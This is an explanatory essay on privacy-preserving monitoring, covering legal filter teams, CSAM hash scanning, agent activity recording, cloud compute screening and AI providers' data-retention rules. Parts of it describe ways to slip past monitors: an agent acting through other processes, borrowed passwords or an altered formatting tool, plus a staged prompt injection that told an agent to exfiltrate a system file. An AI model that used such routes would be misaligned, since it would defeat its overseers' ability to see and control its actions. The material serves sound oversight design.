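Investigators who seize a lawyer's computer are likely to find confidential messages between the lawyer and clients, which US law generally protects from the prosecution. According to an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Justice Department typically uses a filter team of prosecutors and agents from outside the investigation. The team reads the seized material first and passes on only what the law does not protect.

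In June 2019, federal agents searched a law firm in Baltimore. They suspected one of its partners of obstructing their investigation of a client, who was himself a lawyer suspected of helping drug dealers. On the day she issued the warrant, a magistrate judge also approved this procedure for a filter team:

1. The team would consist of prosecutors from a different office, their support staff, computer examiners, and agents of the tax and drug authorities. None of them could otherwise work on the case.
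2. The team would separate protected or possibly protected documents from the rest. It could send the rest straight to the investigators without asking the firm or a judge.
3. From the documents it had held back, the team would pick out those that the warrant covered. It would then try to agree with the partner's own lawyer on which of these to release, some with passages blacked out.
4. If they could not agree, a judge would decide.

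The agents copied about 52,000 of the partner's emails, of which only 116 were to or from the client or contained his surname. Many of the others concerned the firm's other clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting. The agents had refused the firm's request to copy only emails that matched the client's name or other relevant search terms. The government later argued that search terms would have revealed what it was looking for and might have missed relevant emails. Both points are reasonable, and a monitor of AI systems that has to disclose its search terms will face the same difficulty.

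A federal appeals court stopped the review. In *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, King (2019) wrote for the court that deciding whether a document is protected is a judge's job. The magistrate had given that job to the government, a party to the dispute, including agents who were not lawyers. She had also approved the plan before the search, after hearing only from the prosecutors, so she could not have known that more than 99% of the emails would have no visible connection with the client.

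Filter teams have made mistakes in real cases. King cites the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, in which a filter team gave investigators tapes of conversations between lawyer and client. In a more recent Maryland case, a filter team passed on thousands of potentially protected documents, and prosecutors examined some of them. Nobody knows how common such errors are, because some may go unnoticed.

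The appeals court gave the work to the magistrate judge, who was to return everything unrelated to the client and then decide which remaining documents the law protected. The judge still had to look through other clients' emails, but had no stake in their contents. The government objected that this would delay its investigations. King replied that the delay mattered less than the harm to the firm and its clients, and that prosecutors should have expected a challenge. He preferred how a New York court had handled the 2018 search of the lawyer Michael Cohen's office. That court heard from both sides after the search but before the filter team had read anything, then appointed a special master, a neutral person who reviews documents on the court's behalf.

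Filter teams remained in use after the ruling. Morrison Foerster describes the law since then as in flux, and according to the defence lawyers' magazine *For the Defense*, another federal appeals court distinguished its own case from the Baltimore one. In the Baltimore prosecution, the lawyer was acquitted and his client was convicted.

If an AI provider has one department screen conversations before another sees them, the first department is a filter team. Fewer people then read the material, but those who do still work for an organisation with an interest in the outcome.

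### Scanning for known images of child abuse

Photo and messaging services search the material of far more people, nearly all of them innocent. The most common method looks only for images already identified as child abuse. Child-protection organisations compile a list of hashes, short strings of numbers that serve as fingerprints, for these images. The service computes a hash of each image users upload and compares it with the list. Engineers use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Because of this tolerance, an innocent picture will occasionally match.

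There is a strong case for scanning for known images of child sexual abuse. The images record real crimes, and every new copy harms the victim again. A match can lead police to someone who is sharing such images, and sometimes to a child who is still in danger. If an image does not match, no person has to look at it. This kind of search is narrower than almost any other form of surveillance. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) reports that Birgit Sippel, who led the European Parliament's work on the subject, wanted tight limits on scanning but still supported searches for known images.

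A company can do this on its servers only if it can read the images there. In August 2021, Apple proposed to move the matching to its customers' devices, for photos on their way to its iCloud storage service:

1. The device would compare each photo with a disguised copy of the list, so that neither the device nor its owner could tell whether the photo matched.
2. It would attach an encrypted record of the result to the photo. The record of each matching photo would contain a fragment of a key.
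3. Below a threshold of about 30 matches, Apple would not have enough fragments to open any of the records.
4. Above the threshold, Apple could open the records of the matching photos, and an employee would check reduced copies of the pictures. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it.

The threshold matters because many innocent people in a large service would have at least one false match. Suppose an innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of matching and each person stores 10,000 photos. The expected number of false matches per person is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, so about 1% of people would have at least one. In a service with a billion users, that is 10 million innocent people. The chance that a given user would have 30 false matches is about 0.01³⁰/30!, or 4 × 10⁻⁹³, which is effectively zero.

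That figure assumes that false matches occur independently. Someone who keeps 40 almost identical shots of one scene could break the assumption, and so could an attacker who sends a victim pictures altered to match. Because of the threshold, Apple would also have missed a person with 20 known images.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other prominent computer security researchers objected to the idea of scanning on people's own devices. Their best-known argument is that someone can widen the search. Matching software compares numbers computed from pictures, called hashes, so it works the same way whatever the pictures show. To search for a banned political poster, a government would only have to get the poster's hash onto the list, and the phone's owner would not be able to tell. A company could also stop limiting the search to photos on their way to the cloud, since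 a scanner on a device could in principle reach everything stored there.

They also argued that scanning would be less effective than it appears. People who obtain the matching software can alter an illegal image until it no longer matches, or a harmless one until it does. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders had extracted a version of its hashing program from the iPhone's software and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that its servers would run a second check.

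To keep the scanning from being widened to other material, Apple promised to refuse government demands and to use only hashes that appeared on the lists of at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. The second promise is stronger because it doesn't depend on one company's willingness to resist governments, but outsiders would still need a way to check what was on the list. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

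In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to scan for abuse images and for grooming, meaning an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the orders could apply to services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. An independent authority would have to approve each order, which could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming. Member states could not agree, and in November 2025 their governments adopted a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. Critics quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, responded that the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

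Meanwhile, companies that scanned voluntarily relied on a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. In March 2026, Parliament offered to extend it only with new limits. Companies would have been allowed to look only for known images or for material that users or trusted organisations had flagged, and only among people or groups whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected. More than 800 scientists and researchers warned in an open letter that current tools could not reliably detect even known images across hundreds of millions of users. The talks failed, and the exemption expired on 3 April. Germany's chancellor and federal police were among those who criticised the lapse.

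In July, EU ministers restored the exemption until 3 April 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. The exemption does not cover services with end-to-end encryption. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that this rules out scanning messages on a device before they are encrypted, and that a person must confirm a suspected case before a company reports it to the authorities.

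In early December 2026, EU negotiators were still working on a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that they had provisionally left encrypted content out. They had not decided whether voluntary scanning could extend to new images and grooming, or whether it should require specific targets and a judge's approval. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

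This history partly supports both sides of the argument about widening. The Commission's first proposal already went well beyond known images, and grooming is still under discussion. Yet over four years political opposition has led lawmakers to mostly narrow the plan, even though the matching software would have worked just as well with a longer list.

### Design rules that recur

The more successful schemes settle a narrow question before anyone looks at the private material. For the hospital, the question might be whether the agent opened a file outside its permitted set on a given night. However, someone planning to cheat can learn from a fixed question what nobody will check. The auditor can reduce some of that risk by keeping one choice open, as the warhead inspector does. In the hospital's case, the auditor would name the nights to examine only after the hospital hands over a sealed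 log.

A separate gatekeeper should control whether a finding is linked to a name. The airline's gatekeeper is a fellow pilot, and in the Baltimore case the appeals court insisted on a judge or special master. A pilot may lean towards protecting colleagues, but an airline can tolerate that because it wants to learn from mistakes. Prosecutors on a filter team lean towards the people bringing the case. By this standard, the hospital's management is a poor choice to read its doctors' half-formed questions.

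Requiring a set number of signals before identifying anyone works well when each signal is weak and real offenders produce many, but it works badly when one event is serious enough by itself. The hospital, for example, cannot wait for 30 salary files to leak before it asks who opened the first. In such cases, the monitor needs a second, independent check of the event before anyone learns the person's identity.

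The last rule, to use a device that both sides can inspect, is the hardest to apply to AI. An AI monitor is a program that both sides could in principle read in full. But a provider wants to hide its detection rules from people who would use them to escape detection, and Apple's customers could not read the list of hashes on their own phones. An inspector accepted by both sides could examine the program and its rules, but the two sides would then need proof that the program running is the one the inspector approved.

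## How can monitoring leave out software that is not AI?

Before any of these rules can apply, someone has to identify which activity belongs to the AI. The hospital has to do this on one server, where the agent that writes letters runs beside the payroll software. The cloud company may have to do it for a whole data centre of rented computers, using very different evidence.

### Four places to record an agent

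A monitor can record an agent at its connection to the model, at a gateway for its tool calls, in a virtual machine of its own, or in the operating system.

| Where the recorder sits | What it captures | What it misses | Unrelated software it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Prompts, responses, the commands the model asked for and the results it got back | What the commands did on the server | None directly, but a file the agent reads can end up in a prompt |
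| Tool gateway | Each request the agent makes to another program through the gateway | Anything the agent does without the gateway | Only what other programs send back, if the gateway keeps it |
| Separate virtual machine | Everything that runs in that machine | What outside programs do at the agent's request | None, if the agent has the machine to itself |
| Operating system | The programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make | The reason for an action, and its effects on other computers | Everything on the server, unless a filter removes it |

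The provider can record the model interface without installing anything at the hospital, because every prompt and response passes through the provider's computers. The payroll program never appears in this record. But if the agent opened the salary file and sent the contents to the model, the provider would receive the salaries along with the evidence. And if the agent ran a script that copied the file without reporting back, the record would show the script but nothing about the file. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to recorders built into an agent's own software, which lose track of the agent as soon as it runs a shell command.

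A gateway is a checkpoint between the agent and the programs it uses. *Enterprise AI agent workspace*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, has one gateway for models and another for workplace tools. Both keep the passwords, rules and logs outside the agent's workspace. Without a password for the patient records, an agent can't easily bypass the gateway to reach them. If the hospital's agent had only two tools, one that opens a record and one that saves a draft, a gateway log would cover nearly everything it did and leave out the payroll. If it also had a tool for running any command, the log would include the command but not its effects.

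OpenAI already gives business customers roughly this kind of log for its workspace agents, which staff share for routine jobs. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), the log covers each run, the messages the agent writes, its calls to connected apps, and each time it reads or changes its memory. OpenAI aims to have 99% of events in the log within 30 minutes, which is soon enough to answer the payroll clerk's question the next morning but much too late to stop the agent. OpenAI also separates access to some records of conduct from access to content. According to its *Compliance API documentation*, an administrator can grant access to app or audit logs, but only the workspace's owner can grant access to conversation messages.

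### Giving the agent its own computer

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, with its own operating system and files, that runs on a real one. If an agent has one to itself, a monitor can record everything inside it without having to separate the agent's activity from that of unrelated software.

OpenAI's "dots", launched in September 2026, work this way. They are agents that run around the clock on tasks such as preparing invoices. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) states that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes that computer as a cloud virtual machine, separate from the user's device unless the user links the two. The user can open the virtual machine at any time to check on the work, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

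This is a cleaner separation than a filter can provide, but it has limits. A dot can reach more than 4,000 apps. When it changes an entry in an accounting app, for example, the change happens on someone else's computer, so the dot's machine holds only one side of the exchange. Users can also let a dot control their own PC, which mixes its activity with theirs again.

The same difficulty arises when someone builds the separation at home. Long (2026), in *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, describes moving his coding agents into a virtual machine and leaving his desktop and browser outside. The agents still needed the internet, a graphics chip shared with the desktop, and keys to outside services such as GitHub, where programmers store code. Each of these is a way out of the virtual machine, so a monitor would need a record of what passes through each one.

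The hospital could put its agent in a virtual machine on the rented server and give that machine no route to the payroll. The agent would request patient records over the network, and the records system would log each request. An auditor could then take the full record of the agent's machine without seeing any payroll jobs, though that record would still contain the letters.

Some agents are hard to move off the user's computer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands there because many programmers have set up their laptops in ways that would take work to reproduce elsewhere. OpenAI instead limits what those commands can do, as its *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains. By default, they can write only inside the project's folder and can't use the network, but they can read most of what the user can read. OpenAI chose this because ordinary programming tools depend on files all over the machine,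 and it acknowledges that sensitive files outside the project may remain readable. With the same settings on the hospital's server, if the agent's account had access to the payroll folder, the agent could open the salary file without breaking any limit.

### Recording in the operating system

If the agent has to share a machine, the operating system is the best place to find out who opened a file, because every program has to go through it. It is also where a careless monitor would expose the most. AgentSight, the tool that Zheng and colleagues built, deals with this by filtering events before they reach the monitor. It uses eBPF, a facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system:

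1. The filter starts from the agent's process. A process is a running program.
2. Whenever that process starts another, the filter adds the new one to a family tree, and it does the same for every later generation.
3. The filter passes on events only from processes in the tree. It drops the rest inside the kernel.
4. A second probe reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer has them in unencrypted form.
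5. Another program matches the two streams. It looks for actions that come within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response from the model, and for file names or commands that appear in both.
6. A language model reads the combined record and judges whether anything looks suspicious.

The third step does the most to keep the hospital's payroll software out of the monitor's log. The kernel handles that software's events with or without monitoring, and the filter discards them in the kernel. This depends on the filter's settings, and anyone with the authority to change them could use the same tool to monitor the payroll software. The fourth step collects content, which an auditor who only wants to know about one file doesn't need. The hospital could keep the first three steps and leave out the rest, but it would lose the link between an action and the instruction behind it.

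AgentSight slowed its test agent by an average of 2.9%. It added 3.4% to the time the agent took to study a collection of code, 4.9% to a code-writing task, and 0.4% to compiling a project. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with the tool and three times without it, using one agent on one server, so the slowdown could differ on a busy hospital server.

AgentSight was also tested on a staged attack. A project's instructions sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt told the agent to read a system file that lists user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the language model recognised the attack. One success in a staged test is weak evidence of how often the tool would miss a real attack or raise a false alarm.

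### Whose action was it?

The family tree correctly identifies the agent's actions as long as they are performed by the agent or something it started. Suppose the agent asks the payroll program, which was already running, to export a report, and the payroll program opens the salary file. The payroll program is not in the agent's tree, so the filter discards the record of the file being opened, even though the agent caused it.

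OpenAI gives a similar example in its article on Codex. An agent could alter a formatting tool inside the project's folder. If the user's editor runs that tool on every save, the altered code would run outside Codex's limits. Its actions would appear in the family tree under the user's editor.

The monitor can also make the opposite error and include software that is not AI. If the agent starts the payroll program for any reason, the program becomes the agent's descendant, and the monitor will receive every file it opens until someone restarts the payroll program.

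In these cases, it helps if the program that receives a request knows who sent it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and co-authors, proposes agent identifiers, which show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. The paper compares them to watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text, images or sound as AI-generated, but identifiers would also cover an agent's use of outside tools and services. The paper also considers real-time monitoring and activity logs, and notes that each of the three measures has more and less intrusive versions.

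The simplest way to identify an agent is to give it its own account. The Indian Express reports that companies can give a dot its own identity and credentials. The hospital could do the same and give the account no access to the payroll system. If the agent then tried to open a salary file, the payroll log would record the refusal under the agent's name, and the hospital could hand over only the log lines for that account.

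Many agents borrow an account instead. OpenAI's workspace agents can use the connected apps of the person who asked for the job. When they run in the messaging service Slack, they generally use a shared connection or one that belongs to the agent, because Slack cannot pause a job while each person signs in. Both arrangements lose some information. If the agent uses a doctor's account, the app may record everything the agent does as the doctor's work, and if it uses a shared account, the app may have no record of which doctor asked. To recover the missing information, someone has to compare the app's log with OpenAI's.

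Giving the agent its own account also won't help if the agent logs in with a different one. An agent that finds the payroll clerk's password in a file and uses it will look like the clerk to the payroll program. Only a record from the agent's own machine or from the server's operating system would show where the login came from.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software logs, is writing conventions for generative AI. They specify, for example, the name of the field that holds the messages sent to a model, so a monitoring tool can recognise AI activity from many vendors. According to the vendor TrueFoundry, the event that can carry chat history, inputs and outputs is opt-in, so a program that follows the conventions leaves this content out unless someone turns the event on. This is a sensible default for the hospital, which could collect the time and length of each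 model call and the name of each tool without collecting letters.

It is only a default, though. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has "Development" status, and under its rules existing tools should keep their current version unless the user opts into the newer one. Two agents on one server may therefore label the same thing differently. The labels also come from the software that runs the agent, so they cover only programs whose makers chose to add them. A hidden agent, or a script an agent wrote, would produce none.

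Some tools record the user instead. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's Computer History logs what a user clicks and types so that an AI can suggest ways to automate the work. It is off by default. On the payroll clerk's computer, such a log would be full of salaries and almost useless for finding out what the letter-writing agent did.

The best arrangement for the hospital is probably to give the agent its own virtual machine and its own account on every system it uses, and to run an operating-system recorder only inside that machine. If someone asks what happened at 3 a.m., the payroll software's log can show whether the agent's account tried to get in, and the recorder can show whether the agent logged in as someone else. Neither check requires a list of the payroll software's activity that night.

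### What a cloud company can infer

The company that owns the hospital's server can't use most of these methods on its clients, because cloud companies typically design their services so that they can't inspect the programs and data clients run. A government might still want to know which clients are training very large AI models, and a cloud company could report that without knowing what the models are for.

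*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and co-authors, examines what cloud companies could find out. It draws on privacy policies and conversations with people in the industry.

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | Can a client disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | With great difficulty, if at all |
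| Power use, and network traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some companies do | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Not applicable, since the company doesn't collect it |

The bill is useful because clients can't easily falsify it and it reveals little. It shows that a client rented 2,000 chips for a week, but not what they calculated. The paper warns that more detailed measurements, such as how busy each chip is, could expose something about a client's data.

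The type of chip is enough to rule out most software. The largest AI systems run on accelerators, chips specialised for doing many simple calculations at once, which software such as a payroll program doesn't need. Accelerators are also used for other work, such as graphics and scientific simulation, so a client with thousands of them might be forecasting the weather. According to the paper, a cloud company could probably tell these uses apart from measurable properties of the job. The paper also rates detecting large-scale training and large-scale inference, the everyday running of a finished model, as "likely feasible". This is an assessment of what should be possible, so a regulator would still want error rates from working data centres before acting on the results.

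### Reading the power meter

Power use is an attractive clue because someone can measure it from outside the computers. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference depends on when people send requests, so its power use varies more randomly.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain on power networks, describes training as a steady load when averaged over an hour. The chips often run at close to 80% of capacity for days or months. But many chips sometimes go idle together, and a facility's power draw can then drop within seconds from nearly full to about 20% or 25%, and recover just as fast.

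Another sign is how much spare power capacity remains. Operators can overbook their power supply if their servers don't all peak at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of how far they can do this. The margin was about 3% for training, because the servers do peak at once, and about 21% for inference.

These differences are clearest when a building does one thing at a time, which is unusual. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) therefore models a harder case, in which one meter covers a whole data centre:

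total power = one large training run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. In the comparison case, inference replaces the large training run and everything else stays the same. A detector has to distinguish this case from the one with the large run. The small fine-tuning runs make this difficult because each has a rhythm in the same range as the large run's, so the meter picks up faint signs of training even when no large run is under way.

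The loads in this test come from a mathematical model, so how well the test predicts performance in a real building depends on how realistic that model is. The test could be too easy because the inference that replaces the large training run has the same share of peak power but uses less on average. A detector might partly be responding to that lower average, and it would then do worse in a data centre where demand for inference was unusually high.

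Mixing different jobs on the same chips is likely to cause more trouble. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre that gives inference priority and runs training jobs on whatever chips are left, with jobs based on records from an MIT computing cluster and Microsoft's cloud. The mixture evens out total power demand, although rapid rises and falls persist. A cloud company that mixed jobs only to save money would therefore unintentionally hide some of the pattern in its power use.

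A meter on the whole building can suggest that a large training run is in progress, but it can't show which client is responsible. To identify the client, the company has to check the bill or measure each client's machines separately.

### Clearing most customers with arithmetic

The bill can settle one question almost by itself. Suppose a government wants to know who has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, and the time they need is:

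10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 8 | About 99 years |
| 100 | About 8 years |
| 1,000 | About 290 days |
| 10,000 | About 29 days |
| 100,000 | About 3 days |

A client that rents eight chips can't reach the threshold in any relevant period, whatever program it runs. So the cloud company can rule out the client without knowing whether it is training a model, forecasting the weather or leaving the chips idle.

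The same calculation works with the hours of use shown on a bill. The threshold equals 25 billion chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. The company could add up each client's hours over a year or two and look more closely only at clients above a cut-off.

The cut-off should be well below 6.9 million chip-hours, because that figure assumes a typical rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and a skilled client might do better. If the chip's maximum were 10¹⁵ operations a second, a client could in theory reach the threshold in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Using the maximum rate flags more clients who haven't reached the threshold, but it can't miss one who has, provided the hours are right. Even at that rate, eight chips would need about 40 years to reach the threshold.

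*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends this kind of first filter and expects it to exclude the vast majority of jobs. The filter fits structured transparency well because it answers an agreed question using information the company already has.

The check shows only whether computing use exceeds the threshold. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so someone could misuse a powerful model on a handful of chips and still pass. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards could also stay far below the threshold. The hospital's agent would pass too, and its regulator would learn nothing about the salary file.

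### Splitting and disguising a job

A client who knows the cut-off may try to stay below it. Slowing the job down doesn't work if the company adds up hours over a long enough period, because the total stays the same, but splitting the job can work.

A developer could divide 10,000 chips among 20 accounts, each in the name of a different company. Each account would have 500 chips and perform 5 × 10²³ operations in 29 days, a twentieth of the threshold, so no single bill would look unusual.

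If one client trains a model through accounts that appear to belong to 20 unrelated companies, the cloud company has two ways to notice. It can check who really controls the accounts. Names and addresses are easy to fake, but few clients rent hundreds of chips, so the company could afford the kind of checks banks make on high-risk customers. It can also look at network traffic. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results, and 20 unrelated companies would have little reason to send each other so much data. Training methods that exchange results less often would weaken this sign.

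Splitting the job among several cloud companies is harder to detect because no single company sees the whole job. The companies would have to report large clients to a common body or compare records. Secure multi-party computation could let hospitals count incidents without sharing their figures. It might also let cloud companies add up one client's hours, but they would first have to recognise that they were serving the same client.

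A developer could disguise training by running pointless calculations whenever its chips would otherwise be idle, so that power use no longer rises and falls. This costs more because the extra calculations use electricity, and it may slow the training. The bill would still include all the hours of chip use. A developer could also admit to using the chips but claim that it was forecasting the weather. Billing records can't show whether that claim is true, and power records might not either.

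Splitting and disguise limit screening, but it is still useful. It can reliably clear small clients whose identities the company has checked. It is much weaker against a rich developer willing to use false names and several suppliers, and it doesn't cover a developer that owns its data centre and pays no cloud bill.

### Checking the chips themselves

An inspector might want to confirm what the few large users left after screening were doing with their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* reported in 2024 that a cloud company mostly couldn't verify the details of a job without seeing the client's code or data. It suggested that secure enclaves might eventually let a client prove selected facts about a job while keeping the rest private.

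In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a different method, in which a chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could check later. The developer would keep a record of the training run. The inspector would then choose some chips, and the developer would have to show that the declared run produced the weights in those chips' snapshots.

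Because the inspector chooses chips at random, a small sample is enough to find a large secret job. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 500 of them, or 5%, for an undeclared run. If the inspector checks 90 chips, the chance of missing all 500 is about 0.95⁹⁰, or 1%. If the run used only 50 chips, the chance of missing it would be about 64%, but it would need almost 16 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. These figures assume that every sampled chip used in the secret run has kept a usable snapshot from it.

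The method is harder to apply to chips that run other software. A chip that was forecasting the weather has no weights to save, so its owner would need another way to show that it wasn't training a model. If the only way were to show the inspector the program, the check would expose software that monitoring was supposed to leave out.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees go further by placing a secure processor beside the accelerator, inside a casing that reveals tampering. The processor monitors the accelerator and enforces rules that the parties have agreed on, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The parties can update these rules without replacing the hardware, which is useful while AI is changing quickly. But whoever controls the updates could also widen the monitoring, much as Apple's critics feared that someone would add to its list of images.

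Layered schemes from 2025 and 2026 combine several checks, so that someone who evades one must still evade the others. The layers might include chip features, separate devices that monitor network cables, and interviews with staff. If three independent checks each missed 20% of violations, all three together would miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. Real checks are unlikely to be that independent. For example, a developer who hid a whole building of chips would evade both the chip features and the network devices, and inspectors would find out only if a member of staff told them.

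Cloud companies already collect much of the evidence needed for screening, such as bills, chip counts, power readings and network measurements, for their own purposes. What's missing is mainly a rule about who combines these records and who sees the combined data. Weight snapshots and flexible guarantees are still only designs. Chip makers would have to build them into new chips, or data centres would have to add them to chips already in use, and both sides would have to trust the result. An inspector would also need a reliable count of the chips in existence, because checks on declared chips can't find undeclared ones.

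## How do AI companies look for misuse when their staff may not read the conversations?

Unlike a cloud company, a provider doesn't have to separate AI activity from other software, since everything that reaches its model is AI activity. Its difficulty is that the hospital's letters arrive at its computers in readable form, because the model can't work on them otherwise. The provider wants to know if anyone is using the model to plan a break-in, but the hospital doesn't want anyone at the provider to learn about its patients.

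### The usual arrangement

Programs do most of the monitoring. Classifiers sort each request into categories such as "harmless" or "possible cyberattack" as it comes in, and the provider can block the worst requests immediately. The provider also stores conversations for a limited time so that staff can read any that a classifier has flagged. Anthropic argues that even as the programs improve, human readers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

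Storing conversations is standard on consumer plans. Anthropic kept the conversations of its Free, Pro and Max users before it changed its rules for businesses in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI never offered zero data retention (ZDR) on its Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

Businesses can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which Anthropic enables separately for each organisation, according to its *API and data retention*. The classifiers still check each request as it is processed, but nobody can review it later.

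Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic keeps classifier results for ZDR customers so that it can enforce its usage policy. If its automated systems flag a session, it may also keep the prompts and responses for up to two years. If a classifier mistook a letter about a patient's overdose for a request to make poison, Anthropic could keep that letter for two years while discarding thousands of less sensitive ones within moments.

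How customers get ZDR varies by company. IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention in AI*, a vendor's guide covering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, describes arrangements that range from having a programmer change a setting to having the customer amend its contract.

The rules also depend on who sells the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out rules that vary by model. The table compares these rules with the terms Anthropic and OpenAI offer directly. Claude Fable is Anthropic's most capable family of generally available models.

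| Service | Text that someone keeps | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models, under ZDR | Flagged sessions | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | Everything | Anthropic | 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, through Bedrock | Everything | AWS | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI models through Bedrock, except four open-weight ones | Flagged traffic | AWS | Up to 30 days |
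| OpenAI models from OpenAI, under ZDR | Images flagged as possible child abuse | OpenAI | Not stated |

Who reads the hospital's flagged letters therefore depends on where it buys Claude. If it buys from Anthropic, an approved Anthropic reviewer would read them. If it buys the same model through Bedrock, an AWS employee may read them, and AWS does not pass the text on to Anthropic. But if the hospital already rents its server from AWS, using Bedrock would give more data to the company that hosts its patient records.

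### Filtering prompts before they leave

A customer can also limit what the provider receives. The hospital's software could replace each patient's name and number with a code, keep the list of codes on its own server, and put the names back when the draft returns. This barely hinders the provider's monitoring, because patients' names don't help detect cyberattacks.

The filter would have to check the results of every tool call as well as what the doctors type, because when the agent opens a patient's record, the contents go into its next prompt. The codes also leave the rest of the letter unchanged. A rare disease, an age and the name of a village may be enough to identify someone, and the agent can't write a useful letter if the filter removes the disease.

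Customers can filter for misuse too. Anthropic advises them to use Claude or a moderation service to flag harmful prompts, and to have their own staff review those prompts and restrict or remove users who repeatedly break the rules. Customers on Bedrock can also save prompts and responses in their own storage for evaluation. A hospital, for example, could then deal with an employee's misuse without involving the provider.

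None of this helps if someone steals the hospital's API key. The thief would send requests directly to the provider, bypassing the hospital's filter. Only someone who monitors traffic arriving at the provider can catch that.

### The 30-day rule and what became of it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, while only approved partners can use Mythos. For these models and later ones of similar ability, Anthropic required data to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR), to find misuse that is visible only across many requests.

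Anthropic blocked its staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log recorded each access, and the reviewers could not suppress it. Customers could also switch on storage for a single workspace, a separate area within their account, and keep ZDR everywhere else. The hospital could have used Fable to plan staff rotas and an older model for the letters.

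These measures protect well against employees who might snoop, but they did not resolve customers' objection. Help Net Security reports that customers accepted the need for review but did not want Anthropic to do it. Many of them work under rules about who may see legally privileged papers or drug-safety reports, and they already have staff with the right training and clearance. Storing the data at Anthropic also meant that one more company held it, so they would have had to notify their own customers and rework contracts.

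CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* claims that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. That claim is too sweeping, because the GDPR covers personal data rather than business secrets, and it regulates storage without banning it. But a company that has promised its clients not to share their files may be unable to use the model even if the GDPR allows it.

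In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* adds that the company didn't apply the rule to the latest version of Opus, another of its models.

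OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule. On 19 August, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, 12 weeks after its rule took effect. EFS moves the stored text to the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November.

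The 30-day rule is still the default for the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which have included Fable 5.2 since 9 November. But from September, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications until EFS was ready. On Bedrock, this exception runs until 31 December.

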